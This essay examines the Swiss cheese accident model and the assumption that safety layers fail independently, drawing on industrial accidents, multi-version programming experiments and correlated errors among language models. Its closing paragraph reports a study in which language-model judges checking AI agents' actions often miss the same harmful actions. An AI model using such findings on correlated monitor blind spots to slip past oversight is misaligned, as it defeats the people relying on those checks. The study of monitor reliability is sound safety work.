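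The tension remained ten years later. In 2020, Leveson described a general chain-of-events model in which each event is necessary and sufficient for the next. She listed the assumption that events and layers fail independently as one of the same model's limitations.

Leveson may have had two relations in mind. One is between the stages of the hazard's progress, each of which depends on the stage before. The solvent reaches the level of the alarm only if the operator has not stopped the pump, and it reaches the switch only if nobody has answered the alarm. The other relation is between the states of the layers. The alarm has been silent since last year's budget cut, so its failure has nothing to do with today's phone call. Leveson could consistently say that the hazard passes the layers in sequence and that users of the model assume the layers' weaknesses are unrelated.

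On this reading Leveson does not contradict herself, but her comparison with dominoes then means only that a hazard meets one layer before another, which is true of any defence in depth and is not a flaw. The reading also does not fit her 2020 text very well, because there she counts the failures of protective devices among the events that lead to one another. That is false for the solvent tank, where the alarm failed long before the operator's lapse and so cannot have been caused by it.

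Hopkins grants in a footnote that layers of defence are often not fully independent, and that sometimes the collapse of one causes the collapse of the rest. He adds that this is not the fault of the model. Where this happens, however, a row of dominoes would describe the defences better than a row of cheese slices. The real weakness of the Swiss cheese picture is then that it shows too little causation between layers, not too much, as critics who liken it to dominoes claim.

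### Newton's third law

Dekker calls the model linear for a different reason. In *Safety Differently*, which Hopkins quotes at length, he writes that it perpetuates old "Cartesian-Newtonian" ideas about cause and effect. Newton's third law states that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, which Dekker takes to mean that every effect must have an equal cause. He argues that accidents do not follow this rule, because small and banal features of normal work can slowly degenerate into enormous disasters.

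Hopkins answers that the third law has no such meaning. When a finger presses a trigger, the trigger pushes back with equal force, which has nothing to do with the death the bullet causes. Hopkins is right about the physics, but his answer does not refute Dekker's observation about accidents. That observation is no objection to Reason, however, because his model leads to the same conclusion. The operator's lapse of a few minutes caused a large spill because every other layer was already open. With those layers intact, the same lapse would have done almost no damage.

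Dekker also draws on Newton's determinism, in which somebody who knew the complete state of a system could work out both its future and its past. Nobody has such knowledge of a workplace, so Dekker doubts the value of working backwards from an accident to its causes. Hopkins replies that investigators who use the Swiss cheese model are not trying to predict anything. They look for but-for causes, and an investigator can know that a working alarm would have prevented a spill even if they could not have foreseen it.

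That is a good reply for simple cases, but a statement about what would have happened also rests on assumptions. An investigator who says that a working alarm would have prevented the spill has to assume that somebody would have answered it. If the layers interact, she also has to ask what else a working alarm would have changed. For example, the operator might have watched the gauge less closely. But-for reasoning gets harder the more the layers affect each other, and Hopkins does not discuss this.

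They disagree about hindsight for a related reason. Hopkins accepts that knowing the outcome biases people who are assigning blame, but thinks it helps people who want to prevent the next accident. This division seems too neat, because an investigator with no interest in blame can still overrate the hole that this hazard went through and neglect a worse one next to it.

### Two pilots who met the standard

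Step 3, about separate layers, is stronger than the comparison with dominoes. Dekker, crediting Leveson, describes the "decomposition assumptions" of people who judge a system by inspecting its parts. They assume that each part works fairly independently, so that their findings still hold once the parts are put back together. They also assume that the assembly is straightforward and that any interactions are free of unexpected feedback.

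Dekker writes that the Swiss cheese picture "may unintentionally sustain and propagate" these assumptions. He words this carefully, accusing Reason at most of making a drawing that people can misread. The picture shows the system as a row of separate layers, with the accident's path running through them in a straight line. The straight line matters least, because the layers would be just as separate if the arrow were crooked.

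He discusses the crash of Helios flight 522, a Boeing 737 that took off from Cyprus in August 2005 and did not pressurise properly. A warning horn sounded in the cockpit, but it was easy to misunderstand because the same horn is used on the ground to warn that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off. At 14,000 feet the oxygen masks dropped in the cabin, and at about the same time another alarm warned that the electronics were getting too little cooling air.

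The captain was German and the co-pilot Cypriot, and both had met the required standard of English, which covered checklists and routine calls to air traffic control. Dekker suggests that this did not prepare them to work out an unfamiliar problem together while the lack of oxygen was confusing them. The captain left his seat to look for the circuit breaker that would turn off the new alarm and passed out on the cockpit floor. The co-pilot lost consciousness after him. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran low and one engine stopped. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards.

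An examiner who tested either the captain or the co-pilot alone would have found no hole. If Dekker is right, the weakness lay in the combination of the two. Only an unusual fault would expose it, because their English was good enough for a normal flight.

His account is provisional because he wrote before the formal investigation had confirmed the details. He also concedes that the Helios 522 crash could be described as a series of component failures, and the pressurisation system did have a problem. A follower of Reason could add that the airline's hiring policy was a latent condition. These explanations are easier to give in hindsight, since an inspector checking a list of layers before the crash would have had no particular reason to test the two pilots as a pair.

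Supporters of the model have also noticed the problem. AHRQ warns in its glossary that the picture may make the slices and their holes look independent when they are not. *Hot cheese* offers a replacement that keeps the cheese metaphor but aims to portray the layers more realistically.

### From the picture to the work

Step 4 is a claim about what people do with the picture, and the critics offer little evidence for it. Most of the health professionals in Perneger's survey agreed that closing a hole would make a system safer, but he asked them what the picture meant, not how they worked. Dekker's evidence comes from airline quality assurance, in which staff check that crews, components and flight data stay within set limits. Regulators have moved from inspecting aircraft parts to inspecting the airlines' own quality systems, and they call this "system oversight", but Dekker points out that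 those quality systems still consist of checks on parts.

This shows that an industry can work part by part, but not that anybody learned to do so from Reason. Regulators were short of money and staff, and checking a component against a standard is cheaper than studying how a whole crew copes with surprises. The influence may even run the other way, since people who already inspect parts for a living would naturally take to a picture of separate slices.

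For step 5, that some accidents happen without any broken part, Leveson cites the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw that involved its thrust reversers. She says the crew and the software both did exactly what they had been instructed to do. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that such losses are growing in number and importance as engineers add software and make systems more complex.

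One good example is enough to show that such accidents happen, but how common they are is less certain. In 2020, Leveson wrote that most of the accidents she sees today result from errors in system design, which is an expert's impression and not a count. In her more measured 2026 paper, she says that many losses still come from failed components, and that her approach extends the old assumptions about causes instead of discarding them.

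Step 5 requires cases of interaction, in which one part's operation changes how another works or what it has to deal with. An accident can defeat many layers without such interaction. Leveson discusses the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, where cost cutting weakened many of the plant's safeguards at once. That is a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several layers fail together without any of them causing another to fail.

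The conclusion in step 6 is too strong if "misses" means that investigators see nothing. If an operator stops watching a gauge because its alarm is reliable, and the alarm then fails, an investigator thinking in terms of slices will find both holes, the failed alarm and the unwatched gauge. The plant then retrains the operator and installs a better alarm, which gives her even less reason to watch the gauge.

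The link between two layers is even easier to overlook before an accident. An inspector tests the alarm and finds it excellent, then watches the operator for an hour and finds her attentive, as most people are when they are being watched. He approves both layers, although on an ordinary day only the alarm is protecting the tank. Inspecting either layer more thoroughly would not help him much, because he would need to find out what the operator does when she trusts the alarm and nobody is watching.

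Two of the five meanings of "linear" do not fit the Swiss cheese model at all, because in Reason's account the holes do not cause one another and a small lapse can lead to a disaster. The hazard does pass through the slices in a fixed order, which is harmless, but the holes need not appear in a fixed order. The drawing that shows only the slices does lack feedback, though Reason at least began to correct this with his double-headed arrows of 1995.

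The most damaging criticism behind the word "linear" is that layered models assess each part separately, and adding arrows for feedback would not fix this. The alarm affects the operator in one direction only, which is not feedback, but that effect is enough to make separate inspections misleading. Including senior managers in the model does not help much either if the inspector then approves each manager separately. To assess the Helios 522 pilots as a crew, an examiner would have had to put them in a simulator together, give them a fault that no checklist covered, and listen to them try to solve it in English.

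## Whether layered defences assume that layers fail independently

Failure rates for individual layers have the same limit as separate tests of the two Helios pilots. An inspector who knows how often each layer fails cannot work out how often they all fail together without an assumption about how their failures are related. The usual assumption is independence, meaning that one layer's failure is no evidence about another's.

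Leveson argues that the Swiss cheese model assumes that layers fail independently, and Hopkins thinks she blames the model unfairly. Both could be right, but about different things, because people use "the model" to mean the drawing, Reason's writing, or engineers' calculations about layers. How much the dispute matters depends on how wrong those calculations can be.

### The product rule and the general rule

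A layer's miss rate is the share of cases it should stop and does not. If three layers fail independently, the share of cases that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates:

P(all three miss) = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

If three layers each miss 10% of cases and fail independently, together they would miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A fourth such layer would reduce this to 0.01%. Multiplying the miss rates is attractive because it implies that a few mediocre safeguards can make an excellent defence.

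Another rule holds whether or not the layers are independent:

P(all three miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has) × P(third misses, given that the first two have)

The two rules agree when the conditional probabilities equal the ordinary miss rates. An inspector who tests each layer separately on a representative sample of cases learns only the ordinary rates. To learn the conditional probabilities, she would have to test the second layer on the cases that got past the first.

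The layers' ordinary miss rates put only loose limits on how often all the layers miss the same case. If three layers each miss 10% of cases, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from zero, if no case defeats all of them, to 10%, if they miss exactly the same cases. The product rule, which assumes that the layers fail independently, gives 0.1%.

### Three proofreaders

Suppose an encyclopedia contains 10,000 misprints and the publisher hires three proofreaders, each of whom misses 10% of the misprints. A misprint survives only if all three miss it, so the product rule predicts that 10 will survive.

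But 5% of the misprints are hard to spot, such as a wrong date in a sentence that otherwise reads well. Each reader misses 90% of these and about 5.8% of the rest, so she still misses 10% overall (450 hard misprints and 550 others).

| Misprints remaining (rounded) | Hard | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| After the first reader | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
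| After the second reader | 405 | 32 | 437 |
| After the third reader | 364 | 2 | 366 |

About 3.7% of the misprints survive all three readers, 37 times as many as the product rule predicts. The second reader misses 44% of what the first missed, and the third misses 84% of what the first two missed. Their miss rates rise because each reader removes most of the easy misprints and leaves the next a larger share of hard ones, not because the later readers are less careful. A fourth reader of the same kind would still leave about 328 misprints, while the product rule predicts one.

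The readers' failures are related because the same misprints are hard for all of them, even if the readers have never met and none of them causes another to miss anything. The difficulty of a case is therefore a common cause of failure, although nothing in the publisher's office has broken down.

### Neglected plants

A common cause of failure can also lie in the layers' shared environment. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which can cool the plant alone. If one pump fails to start, that suggests the pumps are working in a stressful environment, which makes the other more likely to fail too. If the pumps failed independently, the first failure would be no reason to worry about the second pump.

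Littlewood takes this reasoning from a 1987 model by Hughes, who counted maintenance policy as part of the environment. In the worst case, all pumps of a type fail in one environment out of ten and none fail in the other nine. Each pump then has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both pumps in a pair fail is also 10%, so the second pump adds no protection.

The proofreaders' numbers also fit this kind of common cause. Suppose 5% of plants neglect maintenance so badly that each of three layers fails 90% of the time, while in all other plants each layer fails 5.8% of the time. An inspector who finds a failed alarm at an unfamiliar plant should raise her estimate of the probability that the plant is neglected from 5% to 45%. She then has good reason to doubt the automatic switch too, even though the alarm has no effect on it.

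Across all the plants, 3.7% of hazards get past all three layers, but no single plant has that rate. In a neglected plant, 73% get through, and in a well-kept one, about one in 5,000. An engineer who knew which kind of plant she was in could safely multiply the layers' miss rates for that kind, provided that nothing else connected the layers. The product rule fails when someone multiplies miss rates averaged over both kinds.

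### Programs written by separate teams

The best-known mathematical work on joint failure comes from software. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program without talking to each other. The computer would run all the versions and use the majority result. Many assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

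Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs developed independently do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programs that different teams might write to one specification. For each input, some proportion of these programs would fail, and later writers call that proportion the difficulty of the input, usually written θ. In an example of Littlewood's, programming a fly-by-wire aircraft to land in severe wind shear is harder than programming it to cruise in calm air.

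Suppose that a publisher, or an airline, picks two versions at random. For any particular input, the choice of one version has no influence on the choice of the other, so the chance that both fail is θ × θ. But nobody knows which input will come next. The chance of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance, this equals

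mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the product rule's prediction, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If difficulty varies at all, the variance is positive, so joint failure is more likely than the product rule predicts, even if the teams worked in perfect isolation. For the first two proofreaders, the product rule gives 1% and the variance adds about 3.4 percentage points, for a total of 4.4% of misprints that both miss.

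Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so the product rule gives a 25% chance of two tails. The actual chance is 26%, because each coin's result is weak evidence about the condition that affects both.

They prove that versions fail independently only if difficulty is the same for every input that has a chance of occurring. This seems very unlikely for any real task. A low average failure rate does not make failures independent, because programs that almost never fail may still fail on the same rare inputs.

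The error from assuming independence can be large. In one of their examples, nearly 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one version in ten to fail. A single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if versions failed independently, but seventeen under their model. Nobody had measured how difficult inputs are, so they chose plausible values. The example therefore shows how sensitive the answer is, not what happens in practice.

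*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller example that is easier to check by hand, with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time, and two chosen at random both fail 0.37% of the time. The product rule gives about 0.003%. Adding the second program therefore prevents about a third of the failures, far fewer than under the product rule. Littlewood and colleagues admit that the example is contrived.

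These results are averages over many possible pairs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair of programs might have no faults in common and never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that two versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses do not make a system that fails once in a million. Engineers have to measure the reliability of the pair they have built.

With majority voting, adding more versions makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that most programs fail on. By contrast, where any single layer can stop the hazard, adding a layer cannot raise the rate at which all the layers miss it, unless the new layer changes how the existing ones work.

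### Doing better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all the teams as drawing from the same population of programs, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this restriction. They considered "forced diversity", in which a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

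mean of θ_A × θ_B = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than the product rule predicts.

In the encyclopedia example, suppose the publisher replaces the third proofreader with a fact-checker, who compares every date and name with a reliable source. He finds all 500 hard misprints but is a poor speller and misses 1,000 of the other 9,500. His overall miss rate is therefore 10%, the same as a proofreader's, so the publisher could not use that rate to choose between them. But if the fact-checker reads after two proofreaders, only about three misprints survive, compared with 366 after three proofreaders and 10 after three independent layers.

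Showing that a real system has this advantage is much harder. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that negative covariance may prove "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They report one case from experimental data but call it rather contrived. There is better support for the more modest claim that if two methods are equally reliable on average but have difficulty with different things, using both is better than using either one twice.

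A second method should be as reliable as the first, as well as different from it. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who has a good method and wants a second one with different weaknesses. If the second is much less reliable, it may fail even on the inputs that defeat the first, and in that case the manager would have done better to use the good method twice. In the encyclopedia example, a fact-checker too careless to notice wrong dates would be no use, however unusual his approach.

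Keeping teams apart for the sake of independence can be expensive, and it can also remove a safeguard. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, but its certification did not rely on the diversity. Neither decision shows how much diversity would have improved those aircraft.

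For the solvent tank, the shared difficulty might be a batch of solvent that foams. The gauge, the alarm and the switch all sense the level in the tank, and foam could make all three read too low. The concrete wall does not rely on a measurement and holds foaming solvent as well as any other kind, so it is more valuable alongside the three instruments than its own miss rate would suggest.

### The beta factor

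Engineers seldom know how difficulty varies from case to case, so they often use a simpler correction called the beta factor. This is the probability that, when one of several similar parts has failed, the others have failed too from a common cause. Suppose each pump in a pair fails to start on 1% of occasions and beta is 0.1. Then both fail on about 0.1% of occasions, because one failure in ten affects both. The product rule would give 0.01%.

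A beta of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. Littlewood cites a 1981 report by Bourne, Edwards and others that claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The report's example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail no more than once in 1,000 occasions. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 if they failed independently, but only about five times with realistic common causes.

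The beta factor treats common-cause failures as a fixed share of all failures, so an engineer who halves each pump's failure rate would expect joint failures to halve too. This would be right if better manufacturing removed shared and separate faults in equal proportion. If it removed only the separate ones, joint failures would be as frequent as before and beta would double. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which of these happens. A beta taken from older equipment may therefore be least accurate for the very good components that designers most want to rely on.

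### What the drawing leaves out

The famous drawing of the Swiss cheese model shows that a hazard can pass through several slices. It contains no probabilities, so it does not show how often that happens or whether holes in one slice tend to occur together with holes in another. The drawing would be the same for the three similar proofreaders and the team with a fact-checker, although one group lets through about a hundred times as many misprints as the other. It fits any degree of dependence between layers, so it does not assume that they fail independently.

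Even the comparison with cheese suggests that failures in different layers are related. Neighbouring slices of real Emmental have holes in nearly the same places because a single bubble extends through several slices. The illustrations usually scatter the holes, so their alignment looks like bad luck.

People may still assume that layers fail independently. A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute raises this concern about the July 2020 fire aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard. Suppose that closed doors and hatches stop a fire from spreading 90% of the time, and that a sailor on watch finds and deals with a fire equally often. Multiplying the two 10% failure rates gives 1%, which suggests that the crew will control 99% of fires. But poor training or low standards could lead the same crew to leave doors open and keep a careless watch. If the two safeguards always failed together, the second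 would add nothing and the crew would control only 90% of fires.

The article warns that naval leaders will draw conclusions from the image whether or not it contains numbers. This is plausible, although the article gives no example of a commander who multiplied the layers' failure probabilities. It also mentions an argument for the simple image, that it encourages people to attend to their layers whether or not the layers are independent. That argument works for an officer deciding whether to repair a door, but not for one deciding whether a ship with two imperfect safeguards needs a third.

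The more elaborate of Reason's 1997 drawings is better in this respect because it shows how one bad organisational decision might weaken several layers. It does not show which layers share a weakness, but a viewer could not reasonably conclude that the layers are unrelated.

### What Reason wrote

Some of Reason's writing does suggest separate causes. In 1990, Reason attributed several major accidents to a conjunction of "several diverse causal sequences", none of which could have breached the defences alone. The solvent spill was such an accident, since the budget cut, the unfinished repair and the rain were unrelated. Someone who thought all accidents were like this might well multiply the layers' failure probabilities. But Reason does not say that such sequences must have separate origins. The same shortage of staff can lead to two neglected repairs that defeat two different layers.

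His later account of culture involves a common cause. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) asks why an unsafe culture contributes more to organisational accidents than to accidents that befall individuals. He answers that culture is pervasive, which makes it uniquely suited to "creating and sustaining the co-linear gaps in defences-in-depth". One set of attitudes can affect the people who maintain the alarm, write the procedures and train the operators, and so open holes in all their layers at once. The argument therefore depends on layers not failing independently.

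This is strong evidence against Leveson's claim, at least as a claim about Reason's theory. In the passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she adds that the model also assumes "some randomness" in whether the holes line up. That is fair, but events can be random without being independent. Nobody can predict which misprint a proofreader will meet next, but the readers' failures are still strongly related.

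Hopkins makes a similar case based on how accidents happen. He says that if layers were independent and each seldom failed, the chance of all of them failing at once would be exceedingly small. In his view, major accidents happen because layers that should have been in place were missing, not because of such an improbable coincidence. An investigator who asks why they were missing will, he argues, find organisational causes, possibly only a few. On this reading, designers hope for independent layers, but accident investigations show that they fall short of achieving them.

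Hopkins nevertheless relies on a milder assumption that can also fail. He writes that when one layer fails, the next will normally hold, and that if both fail, the third will stop the accident. With the three proofreaders, the second catches slightly more than half of what the first missed, so "normally" is just about right, but the third catches only 16% of what is left. A defence can therefore fit Hopkins's description at the second layer but not at the third, where people rely on it most.

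His remark that dependence between real layers "is not the fault of the model" is therefore only half convincing. Reason did not cause the dependence, and he explained well one way it arises. But an accident model is supposed to help an analyst know what to look for. The picture of the slices gives an analyst no reason to look for attitudes that affect several layers, although the 1998 article does. That is a fair complaint about the picture, even if nothing in it is false.

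### Methods that multiply

Leveson's criticism applies most strongly to calculations such as layer of protection analysis, which chemical plants use to decide whether they have enough safeguards. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out the method in a 2001 book. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, multiplies this by each layer's probability of failing when needed, and compares the result with the frequency the company is willing to accept.

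Suppose that once a year the operator of the solvent tank fails to stop the pump. The alarm fails to bring a response one time in 10, and the switch and the wall each fail one time in 100. The analyst multiplies 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 and gets one spill outside the wall every 100,000 years.

The analyst may count a safeguard only if it is an "independent protection layer", which must be able to stop the accident by itself, be open to audit, and not depend on whatever started the trouble or on any other layer she has counted. If the operator on the phone is also the one who should answer the alarm, the alarm does not count and the estimate rises to one spill in 10,000 years. If the alarm and the switch share a sensor, she may count only one of them.

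The method uses the product rule, so its answer depends on the layers being independent. But the analyst has to check that they are, rather than assume it. An analyst who simply multiplies the miss rates of every safeguard on the site breaks the method's rules.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also requires independence without assuming that nuclear plants already have it. The 2016 revision of its design requirements for nuclear power plants says that the levels of defence in depth must be independent as far as is practicable, so that the failure of one does not make others less effective. The levels run from preventing faults in normal operation to limiting the harm from a release of radioactive material. The agency separately requires designers to take account of common-cause failures, and to decide where they need diverse equipment, spare equipment or physical separation.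 The phrase "as far as is practicable" implies that some dependence will remain, so meeting the requirement does not justify multiplying the levels' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

The same arithmetic is also used in newer fields. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) multiply the miss rates of filters around a language model, but warn that filters built from the same family of models tend to fail together.

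"Independent" can mean two things. An engineer may call two layers independent because they share no parts, power supply or operator. The product rule requires statistical independence, a much stronger condition. Littlewood complains that builders of fault-tolerant software used to confuse such meanings, and spoke as if independently developed versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows why the first kind of independence does not guarantee the second.

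Layer of protection analysis can run into the same problem. An analyst has a good chance of finding a shared sensor, because it appears on a wiring diagram. The diagram does not show a foaming batch, or a maintenance crew that is too busy to test either the alarm or the switch. An analyst could trace every wire around the solvent tank, confirm that the alarm and the switch have separate sensors and separate power, and correctly count both as independent protection layers. Her estimate of the risk would still be far too low for any plant where solvent often foams. She would find this out only by filling the tank with a foaming batch, or something that behaves like one, and checking whether both instruments missed it.

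## Measurements of layers failing together

Software suits this kind of test because a computer can give the same million inputs to many programs and record which of them fail on each one. The best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs fail independently if their programmers never discuss the work. Leveson later criticised the Swiss cheese model. The programs were meant to have their outputs compared by majority vote, not to act as successive layers, but both arrangements depend on how often the parts fail on the same case.

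### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 radar echoes and check fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks, but Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other.

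Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

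The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. To find out whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the chance P that two or more would fail on the same input:

P = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

They compared the number of joint failures this predicts in n inputs with the number they observed, K:

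z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

If the programs had failed independently, their failure rates would imply fewer than 130 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. Under independence, their test statistic z would rarely be far from zero, and a value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The observed failures gave a z of 100.5.

The excess is even greater for larger groups. If the programs had failed independently, three or more would probably never have failed on the same input. In the experiment, this happened on 704 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so by chance it would probably have failed on none of the 323.

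Each program ran separately, so none could cause another to fail. The excess therefore came from common causes and not from interaction.

### The same mistake and the same failure

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

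Programs can share a mistake and still seldom fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of these programs failed on the same input only eight times. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. An engineer therefore cannot measure dependence by reading programs and counting the mistakes they share.

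### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent multi-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the experiment. Avizienis wrote that it measured a "casual programming process" and not the rigorous method he had developed. The critics objected to the short specification, the limited testing and the lack of strict rules for keeping the students apart. They also said that their own experiments had found few shared faults. In one of these, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

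Nearly five years after first publishing their result, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, though they conceded that his inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. The critics' specification was longer partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. More testing might not have helped. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same things as programmers.

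The most convincing part of the reply concerns a larger NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote twenty programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended. Kelly himself took part. This study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Joseph's subtler objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if the majority make the same error. If they make different errors, the voter can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of an interceptor, but not of every system. For example, their 1986 paper describes Swedish railway software that turned the signals red whenever two programs disagreed. Joseph's objection does little to explain away Knight and Leveson's finding,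 because each of the 241 results is a yes or a no, so two programs that get the same one wrong give the same wrong answer. When Knight and Leveson repeated the vote one result at a time, the outcome did not change.

### What remains of the case for diversity

Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, as the product rule assumes, the vote would have failed on about one. An engineer who relied on that rule would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

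Knight and Leveson objected to relying on several versions of a program for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion hours that American regulators expected of critical aircraft systems, but they did not conclude that nobody should use several versions. They also complained that hardly anyone had checked whether the same money would buy more safety spent on testing or mathematical proof. In the original paper, they recommended copying hardware designers, who look for shared ways of failing and change their designs to remove them.

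### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models set up to write and run code on their own. It used the same specification, 200 entry tests and million random inputs. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests.

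More than half of these programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115. Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though they would fit inside one hardly wider than the distance between the outer two. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

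Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that voting among such programs is useful. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's unusual errors but did little about the error that several programs shared. The groups that failed at all had an average of 416 failures, and the worst had 419, so nearly all of them probably contained two programs with the same mistake.

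### Voting on 224 problems

Results from one specification might not hold for others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages, in response to three styles of instruction. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. They counted a vote as reliable only if the majority passed every test for the problem.

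They also calculated how much each vote would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently, and what share of that improvement the vote actually achieved.

| Programs voting | Average reliability | Share of the predicted gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.88 | n/a |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Five | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Five from the same model | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The third row implies that five independent programs would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95. The last row can mislead because single-model groups look more reliable than mixed groups partly for a reason unrelated to grouping: the strongest models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied more of the single-model groups. The share of the predicted gain is the fairer comparison, and it shows that combining five programs from one model adds little reliability.

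Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. No mixture did better than the best model alone, which reached 0.98, so a vote would not have helped someone who knew which model was best, though in practice people may not know.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in sixteen different patterns, but most of them had the same error. They relied on the overall size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

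The sample limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, and they did not test the largest models.

### Errors across developers

Models from different companies also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers in two large collections of test results. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

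Forecasting gives a similar result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but this range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. A surprising election result makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a question set with many surprises would raise the correlation for people too.

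The studies disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Weak programmers make the same simple mistakes, which strong ones avoid. On a test with fixed answers, the few questions that strong models get wrong may be those with a tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

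### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents' actions miss the same cases. On 560 actions that the checks should have stopped, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A fixed set of rules and one judge both missed 1.3%, compared with an expected 1.4%. The test included no adversary that adapted to the checks, so it provides little evidence of how they would perform against one.

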